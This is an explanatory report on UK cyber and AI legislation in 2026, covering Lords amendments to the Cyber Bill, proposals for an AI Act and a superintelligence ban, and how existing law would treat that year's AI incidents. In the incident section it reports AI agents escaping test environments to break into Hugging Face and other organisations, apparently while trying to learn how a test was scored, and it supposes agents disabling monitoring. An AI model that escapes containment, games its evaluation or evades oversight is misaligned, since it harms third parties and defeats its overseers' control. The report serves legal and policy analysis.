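Lord Birt thought the Bill left too much of the economy out of scope and divided responsibility among too many regulators. With Lords Londesborough and Clement-Jones, he proposed replacing the twelve regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience within a year. It would set security standards, fine organisations for serious breaches and require them to adjust to threats from new technology. Ministers would have to consider its recommendations on which further activities to regulate. Lord Clement-Jones also tabled his own version, which would require the Office to explain to Parliament how it would keep expertise in each sector.

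Birt also wanted to regulate software makers, a category that would probably include a developer that sells a model to a water company. They would have had to register before supplying essential services and certify that their products were "safe when used as directed". That certification suits a pump controller better than a frontier model, whose behaviour can change with the wording of a request. Software makers would also have had to tell every affected customer about a new vulnerability within 24 hours of discovering it. But security teams often keep a flaw quiet until they have a fix, because an early warning can also reach attackers.

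Ministers rejected a single regulator, and in June Lloyd gave peers the usual defence that sector regulators know their own fields best. But an AI model is the same in a hospital as in a power station, so if all twelve regulators had to judge it, they would repeat one another's work and might reach different conclusions.

Some sector regulators do have relevant staff. Ofgem sent its director of cyber regulation and artificial intelligence to give evidence to MPs in February, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)* (2026). But Holland warned that the Bill underestimated the capacity regulators would need, particularly as AI increased the speed and number of attacks. His evidence also counts against Birt's Office, because when Scottish public bodies shared a central security operation, uniform expectations sometimes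 obscured the risks that mattered most during real incidents. It would be better for sector regulators to judge how organisations use AI and for AISI to judge the models, which is closer to Clement-Jones's AISI clause than to Birt's Office.

Lord Holmes supported Birt's proposal and had earlier proposed a single AI regulator in his own bill. He put forward 48 amendments to the Cyber Bill, according to Mondaq, and joined Clement-Jones and Lord Arbuthnot in asking for reports every three years, instead of every five, on how the law was working. Arbuthnot separately proposed a report every two years, as PauseAI UK had. If frontier capabilities kept doubling every four months, they would double nine times in three years and 15 times in five. Even reports every three years would be too slow to warn Parliament about a new danger, so PauseAI UK's suggestion of an extra report whenever AISI identified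 a major advance was more useful.

### What happened to the amendments

None of these proposals could have passed in Grand Committee while the government opposed them, because peers do not vote there and a single objection blocks an amendment. The sponsor normally withdraws the amendment or does not move it, and can try again at report stage. The committee sat on 1 and 3 September. By 4 September, its list of remaining amendments started at clause 37, according to UK Parliament, so it had already moved beyond the parts of the Bill where most of the AI proposals belonged.

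| Proposal | Main backers | Whom it would have bound | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report new kinds of AI failure | Spencer, PauseAI UK | Regulated organisations | MPs did not add it |
| Report near misses | Harding | Regulated organisations | Considered the idea in October, then left it out of the four planned measures |
| Add AI products to the digital services list | Kidron, Clement-Jones | AI companies above a certain size | Opposed new duties on developers |
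| Red lines and approval before release | Kidron, Clement-Jones, Harding | AI companies in scope | Opposed new duties on developers |
| AISI guidance | Tarassenko | Digital providers that rely on AI | Kept AISI's work with developers voluntary |
| AISI standards, inspection and enforcement | Clement-Jones | Frontier developers and operators | Kept AISI's testing voluntary |
| Emergency shutdown | Clement-Jones, Kidron, Harding | Data centres and AI providers | Rejected it publicly |
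| Office for Cyber Resilience | Birt, Londesborough, Clement-Jones, Holmes | All regulated organisations, plus software makers | Rejected a single regulator |
| Reports every three years | Clement-Jones, Arbuthnot, Holmes | Ministers | The Bill still said five years on 4 September |

The Lords minutes for 26 October, the day of the report stage, should show whether anyone brought these proposals back and forced a vote. Peers did agree to a clause on AI agents that day, and it overlaps with two of the proposals. Like the red lines, it deals with loss of human oversight, and like Clement-Jones's AISI clause, it provides for inspections and tests. But those powers apply to regulated organisations after an incident, whereas the two proposals would have let AISI act against a developer before anyone suffered harm.

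## The case for a separate AI Act

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to decide which patients to call first for scans, and the model ranks Black patients lower than white patients with the same symptoms. The hospital has duties under the NIS Regulations, but it has no security incident to report, because nobody has hacked it and the software has not crashed. Most of the amendments peers tabled to the Cyber Bill dealt with attacks, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so they would not have helped these patients either.

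People who want a separate AI Act argue that a great deal of the harm AI does is of this kind. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, heard about four examples before it reported on 14 September 2026:

- sexualised deepfakes, which are fake images of real women and girls;
- software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people;
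- software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause;
- cameras that scan and recognise people's faces in public without their consent.

None of these involves a breach of a computer system, and ministers could not address them by widening the Cyber Bill. They could add prisons, police forces and large employers to the list of regulated organisations. Regulators could then check whether the software that scores workers was safe from hackers, but the workers would be no better off. Regulations under Part 3 of the Bill can cover only the security and resilience of computer systems, so they could not impose a duty to score workers fairly. Parliament could put that duty in any Act, but it would then have passed an AI law under another name and left regulators such as Ofgem to enforce it.

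Some catastrophic risks also involve no breach, as when a model explains how to grow and release a pathogen.

Existing laws already partly address these harms. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits the hospital from discriminating, data protection law limits how companies and the police may use images of faces, and sharing a sexual deepfake without consent is a crime in England and Wales. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The case for a new Act therefore depends on how well the existing laws work in practice.

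### Why the committee thinks existing law fails

The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It concluded that many laws may apply to AI but that together they are "patchy and confused", and that several regulators tackle some of the harms but nobody coordinates the regulators.

A warehouse company might rent software to score its staff. If the software wrongly marks a worker as slow and the company dismisses him, he could bring a claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination. But he has little chance of using that right, because he may not know that software had any part in the decision. If he finds out, his employer may be unable to explain the score, since the reasons for a model's results are often unclear even to the people who use it.

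A biased AI model can harm more people than a biased manager of one team, because it can lead to unfair treatment of staff at every company that rents it. Expert witnesses told the inquiry that the government's light regulation would not deal with harms that spread so easily, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

The law also intervenes late, mainly once an organisation puts a system to use, and regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block the release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The FCA faced this problem with Meta's Muse two months later.

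The committee's most important finding for frontier AI is that the large companies that develop AI have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy it. The warehouse company may have accepted standard terms under which the developer takes no responsibility for the scores. Yet the developer chose the training data and is probably the only company that can correct the model. If the warehouse company has to pay compensation, it may stop using the software, but the developer can keep renting the same model to others.

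There is a reasonable objection to moving too much of this liability to developers. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, welcome greater accountability for developers but argue that businesses must remain responsible for how they use AI. They quote David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who says his bank has used automated decision-making on its trading platforms for 20 years and holds a human accountable for every platform. But a warehouse company with 50 staff cannot afford engineers to examine its systems, as Goldman Sachs can. It makes sense to hold the warehouse company responsible for dismissing somebody without checking the score, and the developer responsible for selling a scoring model it had not tested for bias.

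Ministers had already addressed the wider problem in a written answer of 9 March 2026, in which Lloyd said the UK complied with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026)). That answer suits the prisoner's case better than the warehouse worker's, because the Act binds public bodies but generally not private employers. The ICO's evidence is stronger because it comes from the regulator that would have to do the work, but it concerns privacy and personal data and does not address the committee's findings on discrimination or people's difficulty in getting a remedy.

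### What the committee proposes

The committee made 20 formal recommendations about what an AI Act should contain, but did not draft a bill. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail. The Act would sort AI systems and models by the risk they pose to human rights. Using AI to plan a social event would be low risk and carry few duties. High-risk systems would need official approval before anyone could supply or use them, and some uses would be illegal. The committee suggests banning subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. The public would be consulted on the exact list.

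Developers, suppliers and users of high-risk systems would each have a duty of *due diligence*, meaning they would have to take the steps needed to find and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duty would vary with a company's role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee thinks the EU AI Act might be a useful starting point for defining the duty.

If the Act treated the software that scores warehouse staff as high risk, the developer would have to look for bias while designing it and get approval before renting it out. The warehouse company would have to tell its staff that it was using the software and for what purpose. It could not defend a dismissal merely by showing that a manager had clicked "approve", because the committee says a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The worker could complain to a new statutory AI body, which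 could punish the developer and take the software off the market.

The proposed Act would impose several duties that UK law does not place on frontier developers, including assessing risks, allowing outside testing and obeying stop orders. But the committee leaves much of the detail open. It calls for "strong sanctions" without proposing a maximum fine, and wants the Act to set out broad principles, with codes of practice to explain them.

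Sorting systems by use works less well for general-purpose models. The committee gives shopping as an example of a low-risk use, so Meta's Muse assistant might count as low risk whatever its underlying model can do. To avoid this, officials would have to classify the model separately from the assistant. The committee's wording would allow that, because it refers to "AI models" as well as systems.

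The committee also wants the Act to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so is not yet bound by it. The committee asked ministers for a timetable.

The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply to the report. It had not replied by 17 November, and no reply could be found in early December. Any reply would appear on the committee's inquiry page. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said a "wait and see" approach to such a fast-moving industry would mean the government noticed growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a Turkish report.

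### The business committee's bill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants an AI law, but mainly to control dangerous models. In November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the bill would let a new regulator require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

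The committee divides the work sensibly. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI might also help developers stay open with AISI's researchers, although developers would still know that AISI's findings could lead to an order.

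This bill would do more than the human rights committee's to control a model during training, before anyone has decided how to use it, but it would probably do less for the warehouse worker, whose problem is a biased score from ordinary office software.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes introduced a bill in November 2023, nearly three years before either committee reported. It was a *private member's bill*, meaning one from an MP or peer who is not a minister. Peers gave it a third reading on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, but that summer's general election ended its progress before MPs had debated it. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief shows no further stage. Private members' bills lapse at the end of a session, so he would have had to start again after the King's Speech of May 2026.

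The 2023 text of UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require ministers to create an AI Authority that would look for gaps between regulators, make their approaches consistent, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. The Authority would have to take account of the white paper's five principles, which would give them a basis in law. Holmes told peers that he did not want a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024).

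The bill proposes a modest Authority but extensive duties for businesses. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to appoint an AI officer and let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Developers would probably resist this duty most, given how long disputes over copyright delayed the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

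These audits could provide some of the outside testing that UK law lacks, but the bill does not require them before release. It also gives the Authority no power to stop a model, and leaves offences and fines to later regulations. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), Holmes was still asking for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused" law.

### Alex Sobel's bill

Sobel's own proposal is much narrower and more drastic. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of *artificial superintelligence*, a term usually applied to AI far more capable than people. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel was due to introduce it on 8 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign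 group* (2026). His committee published its report six days after that date.

The bill treats a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but it may cover more than the bill's title suggests. A system that could shut down several government departments at once might meet it even if it were poor at everything except hacking.

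A developer may also not know that a system has this ability until after building it. The bill therefore provides for the government to monitor and restrict *precursors*, the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. These might include large data centres, so much of the bill's practical effect would depend on where ministers set the limits.

Sobel's bill also calls on Britain to lead negotiations on an international ban. That is probably the bill's most important part, because a domestic ban would affect Google DeepMind's work in London but not training in California. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States.

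More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Few private members' bills become law, mainly because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date of the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles.

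MPs seem not to have debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first. That would be wrong if the Commons had already debated Sobel's bill. Hansard for 13 November would confirm what happened and whether the bill has a new date.

### Different laws for different problems

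| Proposal | Main problem | Whom it would bind | Trigger | Regulator | Powers and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights committee's AI Act | Everyday harm to rights | Developers, suppliers and users | Level of risk to human rights | New statutory AI body | Prior approval, withdrawal, bans and "strong sanctions" |
| Business committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Dangerous models, including catastrophic risk | Mainly developers | High-risk training, testing or release | New regulator, separate from AISI | Independent checks, pauses, release bans and suspensions |
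| Holmes's bill | Gaps between regulators | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Any development or use of AI | AI Authority | Audits, plus any offences and fines that ministers create |
| Sobel's bill | A system that could defeat the state | Anyone developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Ability to overcome human authorities and seriously damage security | Government monitoring | Outright ban, and limits on precursors |

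The software that scores warehouse staff clearly falls under the human rights committee's Act. Holmes's bill would give the company an AI officer and an auditor, but Sobel's bill would not address a biased score. For a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, the business committee's bill would be the most useful. Sobel's might not apply, because the danger comes from the terrorists and the model may be unable to overcome the authorities.

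The proposals do overlap in one place. The human rights committee would also prohibit very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. This goes well beyond everyday harm to rights. The recommendation had support from others besides the campaigner Sobel. Rijo notes that Lord Alton chaired the meeting that agreed the text, with ten members present.

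The differences matter because a government could pass the AI bill it promised without addressing most of these problems. A witness told the human rights committee in October 2025 that ministers had described the scope of their planned bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. A bill on future frontier models might reduce catastrophic risk, but the warehouse worker would still rely on existing laws.

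### Would one regulator know enough?

Ludlam and colleagues doubt that a single body could understand how AI is used in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They fear it would apply the same rules everywhere and hinder useful systems in sectors that are already strictly regulated.

That is a good reason to keep the sector regulators, but a weak argument against a central body. As with the Cyber Bill, sector regulators could judge how organisations use a model while specialists judge the model itself, including whether its training made it biased. Ludlam and colleagues conclude that the new body should work closely with existing regulators.

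Holmes's Authority would suit this division because its main job is coordination, although it would need stronger powers over developers. The body proposed by the human rights committee would have those powers, but its remit would cover every sector. A good Act would therefore have to specify which decisions it could take without the sector regulator's agreement.

### Would an AI Act soon be out of date?

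Ludlam and colleagues point out that AI products change after release, so an Act written for the current generation may fit the next one badly. If the new body approved the warehouse software in January and the developer changed the model in March, the approval might no longer mean much. But if every update needed fresh approval, the developer might delay a change that made the software fairer. An Act could require new approval only for changes likely to increase the risk, with a code of practice giving examples.

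Holmes introduced his bill before AI agents were in wide use, and it does not mention them. But its definition of AI covers software that interprets data and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective, which describes an agent well enough. This is some evidence that general wording lasts better than a list of products.

The human rights committee takes the same approach, recommending that the statute set out principles and that codes provide the details. However, flexible laws give ministers more freedom to weaken them. Holmes's bill would let ministers use regulations to change the Authority's functions or dissolve it, if both Houses approved. Parliament could avoid this by fixing the regulator's existence and main powers in the Act and leaving only technical matters, such as testing methods, to regulations and codes.

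Patrick Gibbs of Epiphany Dynamics, whom Ludlam and colleagues quote, warned that small companies could face "compliance costs designed for a completely different category of company". This is a fair criticism of Holmes's bill, under which a café that used AI to write its menus would need an AI officer. It applies much less to the human rights committee's plan, because the café's use would be low risk.

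### Could the Cyber Bill delay an AI Act?

Some advocates of an AI Act fear that the Cyber Bill will let ministers claim to have dealt with AI. The evidence for this is limited. Ministers promised both the Cyber Bill and AI legislation in July 2024 and wrote only the first, but they might have neglected AI legislation even without the Cyber Bill.

The risk grew once the Cyber Bill included a clause on AI agents, because ministers can now point to that clause when MPs ask what they have done about AI. But the clause does not prevent a later Act, and the government does not present it as a general framework for AI. What regulators learn from investigating agents might also help Parliament write a better Act.

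Ludlam and colleagues point out that an AI Act would take time, so it cannot deal with the immediate risks to human rights by itself. That is a good argument for a stopgap, but cybersecurity law is the wrong one for these harms. The warehouse worker would gain more from stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, which the human rights committee also recommends. Ministers could change those rules without waiting for a complete AI Act. They could also publish the consultation on binding AI legislation that they promised in January 2025.

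## Which laws would have applied to the AI incidents of 2026

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 were actual or attempted computer break-ins, which cybersecurity law is designed to address, unlike the warehouse worker's biased score. These incidents are therefore a fair test of the government's claim that duties on operators are enough, even when a failure begins with a developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then found that its own models had breached three organisations. Models that AISI was testing took unapproved actions on the internet. In November somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Where the victim was abroad or has not been named, it is useful to ask what UK law would have required if the victim had been in Britain.

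The Cyber Bill was not in force during any of these incidents, so the main laws that could apply were the NIS Regulations, data protection law and the Computer Misuse Act. The answers below about the Bill assume that Parliament passes it with the AI agent clause as the Lords agreed it, and that ministers bring the relevant parts into force.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to Mondaq, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when its agents escaped the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service. ITPro adds that they gained access to the production database. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later discovered that the models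 had also used "publicly exposed credentials" on other services.

If Hugging Face had been a British company, the NIS Regulations would probably have covered it already. It rents out computing power on which customers run models, which looks like a cloud service, and it is almost certainly too big for the small-company exemption. *A New Cyber Order* (Arzuaga, 2026) lists online marketplaces as a type of digital service, but Hugging Face does not fit that category well because most of the models on it are free.

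Under the rules in force in July, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack to the Information Commission within 72 hours, but only if the attack had significantly disrupted its service. An attack in which intruders read a database while the website keeps working might not meet that test. If the database held users' personal details, data protection law would separately have required a report to the same regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put those users at risk.

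The Bill would make the answer clearer. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) explains that a likely impact would be enough to require a report. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could alter those files could harm many of them at once. Under the Bill, Hugging Face would probably have had to send the Commission and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice within 24 hours and a full notice within 72 hours, and to warn affected customers.

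However, Hugging Face knew about the attack by 16 July, so its full report would have been due by 19 July, a day before OpenAI identified its own agents. The report would have described a break-in by an unknown attacker. The centre could still have used it to tell other companies what to look for, but officials would not have learned from it that a developer had lost control of its agents or where else those agents had been.

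The Bill also doesn't specifically require victims to say whether AI was involved. When MPs debated an amendment on new kinds of AI failure in February, the minister called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said that naming AI would "place an undue priority on one category or source of risk", according to TheyWorkForYou. This is a reasonable objection to treating AI attacks as worse than others, but a weaker objection to recording them, since regulators need the information to see a pattern.

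OpenAI would have had no specific UK duty to contain its agents, and no duty to tell Hugging Face or the British government once it knew what the agents had done. If selling access to its models makes OpenAI a cloud provider, it must secure the systems behind that service, but those systems probably don't include a separate test environment. When a peer asked in March about the security risks of autonomous AI with access to organisations' data, Lloyd pointed to the voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice.

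The AI agent clause fits the incident well because Hugging Face would be a regulated person, its systems were compromised, and OpenAI had lost control of the agents. The clause covers incidents that *may* be attributable to a loss of control, so inspectors could have started investigating before 20 July if the speed of the attack or the number of accounts involved suggested AI agents. They would have found traces of the attack at Hugging Face, but OpenAI held the information needed to explain it. Unless Smith's wider reading of the clause is right, OpenAI would have to answer inspectors only if it were itself a regulated person.

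Probably nobody committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into practice targets, but these were OpenAI's own, so it could authorise the attacks. There is no public evidence that staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The exposed credentials would not help the defence, because finding a password does not give anyone permission to use it.

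METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A human who hacked a system for that reason would still be committing a crime.

### The three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking evaluations, and it found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. The details Anthropic released suggest that the models did not escape deliberately. According to Mondaq, Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was closed. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed its findings on 30 July, that the evaluations dated back to April, and that one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems.

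Whether a British victim would have had to report an incident depends on what the organisation does. The cybersecurity rules would have covered a hospital, an electricity company or a large cloud provider. A law firm or a supermarket would have had to report only a breach of personal data. If Anthropic's model had done the same thing to each of them, regulators would have heard about it from only some.

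The bigger problem is that a victim cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. If a British hospital had first learned of the breach from Anthropic on 30 July, it would have had to send its initial notice by 31 July, at least roughly three months after the earliest evaluations. If the impact was minor, it would not have had to send one at all.

This incident is the clearest case of a failure that duties on operators would not cover. Anthropic had the records that revealed the breaches, and it examined them because a competitor had just disclosed something similar. No UK law required it to check whether its tests had stayed within their limits, and it might have had no duty to tell the hospital. Ministers plan to use the AI agent clause to create a duty to notify affected organisations, but this would help the hospital only if Anthropic were a regulated person.

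The clause itself would let inspectors investigate at the hospital if the models' actions count as a loss of control. They should count, because Anthropic did not know that its models were attacking real companies and so had at least lost oversight of them. Anthropic could object that it never lost control, since the models were doing the hacking task it had set them and the only mistake was about where they were doing it. A regulation could avoid this dispute by saying that an agent is out of control when it acts outside the environment its operator intended.

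Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner makes an offence even harder to prove than in OpenAI's case, because staff who believe that only practice targets are within reach do not know that the access is unauthorised. It also makes it difficult to say who should have prevented the breaches, since each company may reasonably have thought that the other had closed the connection. A legal duty to contain tests would need to fall on one of them, most sensibly the developer, because it chooses the model and decides that it needs testing.

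If it happened again, both companies would be more exposed to a negligence claim from the victim, because they now know that a supposedly closed test can reach real systems.

### AISI's own tests

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked websites and tried to insert malicious code during evaluations that AISI ran. Suppose one of the websites belonged to a British clothing retailer and another to an NHS hospital. The retailer would have no duty to report the attack under the NIS Regulations, because a shop that sells only its own goods is not an online marketplace. The hospital would have to report it only if the attack had compromised systems it relies on to provide care, which might not include its public website. Neither the hospital's reporting duty nor the AI agent clause would cover a near miss, such as an attack in which the website's defences blocked the malicious code.

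The developers would have owed no duty here either, and it is less obvious that they should have. They supplied the models by agreement, while AISI chose the tasks, ran the agents and decided how far to isolate them. Rules on developers alone would not have prevented this incident unless those rules required them to train models that stay within their instructions. AISI was acting as the operator, but the NIS Regulations do not cover it as one.

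If the hospital's systems had been compromised, inspectors could have investigated the hospital under the AI agent clause, but they could not have required AISI to hand over its logs. They might well have asked AISI for help, since no other public body knows as much about frontier models. The regulations on expert review should therefore stop AISI from reviewing incidents that began in its own tests, or at least require someone independent to lead the review. AISI has a good record here because it announced the actions itself, but a hospital whose patients were affected would want more than AISI's own account.

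AISI's researchers are unlikely to have committed an offence, for the same reason as at OpenAI and Anthropic, unless somebody noticed the attack and told the agent to carry on.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November and took services offline at 9 p.m. The next day, nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment, according to Cybernews' *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*. The disruption also affected Tell Us Once, which lets families report a death to several departments at the same time. Officials said the incident did not involve ransomware and that nobody had moved any money.

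On the Saturday, the Department for Work and Pensions confirmed "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, 2026). It kept paying pensions and benefits. On 3 December it was still restoring services and had not estimated the cost, according to a written answer (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

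The government treats the attack as AI-enabled but has not publicly identified any AI tools or methods. IBTimes UK cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Nothing published by 3 December suggested that the attack began with a developer losing control of a model.

The NIS Regulations apply by sector and do not cover central government departments as a category. Paying benefits is not among the sectors in the government's *Summary of the Bill*. A public body can be in scope if it provides an essential service, as an NHS hospital does. Some departments enforce the Regulations but do not owe the same duties for their own offices.

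The Cyber Bill would not change this, and it also treats some publicly controlled IT companies separately. Clause 11 describes a digital or managed service provider as "subject to public authority oversight" if public authorities manage or control it, or appoint most of its board. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told MPs that such managed service providers already had to meet the Government cyber-security strategy, which is mandatory for government organisations. But the strategy is government policy, so no independent regulator can fine a department that falls short of it, and the ministers who would have to complain belong to the same government.

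The amendment that 10 Downing Street promised after the attack would commit ministers only to a review that could end with government services left out. PauseAI UK had told MPs in January that leaving out the public sector created an "accountability gap". Its evidence, published by UK Parliament, suggested using a report already required by clause 40 of the Bill to tell Parliament how resilient public bodies are. This would have been a modest improvement, because departments would have faced questions from MPs but not oversight by a regulator.

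Nobody had to report the attack under the NIS Regulations. If the attackers had got in through a private IT contractor large enough to be a regulated managed service provider, the Bill would require the contractor to report within 24 hours, but no public account describes them getting in through a contractor.

If the Bill had covered the department, an initial notice would have been due by the Friday night and a full one by the Sunday night. The department was already working with the National Cyber Security Centre on the Friday, so a deadline would probably have made little difference. An enforceable security duty might have mattered more, because a regulator could have inspected the department's systems before the attack. According to IBTimes UK, the centre said the recent AI-assisted attacks it had seen exploited weaknesses that were not new, and that the tools had made attacks faster,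 more persistent and cheaper. If that was also true at DWP, ordinary security work would have helped whichever model the attackers used. This supports Lloyd's argument that the law should concentrate on protecting the target, and it is an equally good reason for the law to cover government departments.

Data protection law applies to DWP, which holds information on millions of people. The department said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, but unauthorised viewing can also be a breach, and in late November investigators were still examining whether anyone had accessed information. If they found a breach likely to put people at risk, the department would have to tell the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

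If the attackers used a model hosted by a developer, the developer had no duty under UK law to look for such misuse or report it. The AI agent clause would not apply either, because DWP is not a regulated person and an agent that carries out a criminal's instructions is not out of control.

Criminal law applies most clearly here. The attackers committed an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act even if they never got in, and it doesn't matter whether they used AI. They might also be charged with causing serious damage under section 3ZA. That section covers harm to human welfare, including disruption of a supply of money, which could have applied if millions of people had gone without their benefits. But prosecutors need a defendant, and the government had not established who was responsible.

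### Stolen weights

None of the four incidents is known to have involved the theft of a model's weights, which could be more dangerous than any of them. Suppose an American developer keeps the weights of an unreleased model on its own servers, in space it rents in a 20-megawatt data centre near London, and somebody copies them. Under the law in force in early December 2026, probably nobody would have to report this unless the theft also exposed personal data. The NIS Regulations do not cover data centres as such, and an unreleased model is not part of any service the developer sells.

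The Bill would cover this data centre, as its capacity is well above both thresholds that Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* sets out. Whether anybody had to report the theft would depend on how the thief got in. Foot Anstey explains that a data centre includes supporting infrastructure, such as security systems, as well as the building. If the thief had disabled the electronic locks and copied the drives, the data centre's own security would have failed, so its operator would probably have to notify Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours. The operator might also have to warn the developer promptly as an affected customer, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025).

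If the thief had instead logged in from abroad with an engineer's stolen password, the locks, power and cooling would all have worked normally, and the data centre's operator might know nothing about the theft. The developer would know, or could find out, but it would have no duty to report because it does not run the data centre and the servers do not support a regulated service. A thief is more likely to steal weights this way than by walking into a guarded building, so the Bill protects least against the more likely kind of theft. The protection would be stronger if the developer ran the data centre itself, because one company would then be responsible for both the building and the servers.

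Even the operator with the broken locks could dispute whether the theft was significant, because most of the factors in the Bill concern disruption and copying files doesn't disrupt anything. The best counterargument is that the theft compromised the data of the developer, who is one of the data centre's users. Howse wrote in September that ministers had widened the data that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report an incident. The final wording may make this counterargument easier. The special test for data centres would also help, because it includes incidents that *could* have had a significant impact. But Ofcom would still have to judge what a criminal or foreign state might do with a frontier model. AISI is much better qualified to judge this, but it is not one of the bodies that operators must notify.

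The AI agent clause would not apply to an ordinary thief. It might apply if an agent had copied the weights without being told to and the compromised system belonged to a regulated person. The thief would be guilty under the Computer Misuse Act but not of theft, because English courts do not treat information as property that can be stolen. Someone acting for a foreign power could also face up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023 for obtaining a trade secret. The developer would not have committed an offence by choosing a weak password.

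### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose a developer in London finds that its new model can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. The developer decides not to release the model, but lets 200 of its researchers use it for other work for six months. Nobody breaks in, and the computers work normally.

No UK law on cyber security, computer misuse or AI would require the company to tell anyone. There is no incident under the NIS Regulations or the Bill, and the model is not part of a service that the company sells. The AI agent clause would not apply because no system has been compromised. The researchers have permission to use the company's computers, so they commit no offence under the Computer Misuse Act. Data protection law would apply only if the work involved personal data.

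The company might tell AISI voluntarily. If an employee reported the danger and met the legal conditions, the Employment Rights Act 1996 would protect them from dismissal for whistleblowing. The Act covers warnings about threats to people's health or safety, but it would not oblige the company to restrict the model.

In the February debate, the minister said the government was working to reduce AI risks "primarily at the point of use". The researchers are using this model, but no sector regulator oversees their work, because the company is neither a hospital nor a bank. If the model were an agent that had switched off the company's monitoring, the answer under the clause might change, but only if the monitoring also protected systems behind a regulated service. A company could avoid that by keeping its research computers separate from those systems, which is otherwise a sensible precaution.

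### How certain these answers are

The table assumes that the Bill is in force and that each victim is in the UK.

| Case | Who would have to report | Did the developer have a specific duty beforehand? | Would the AI agent clause apply? | Did anyone commit an offence? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
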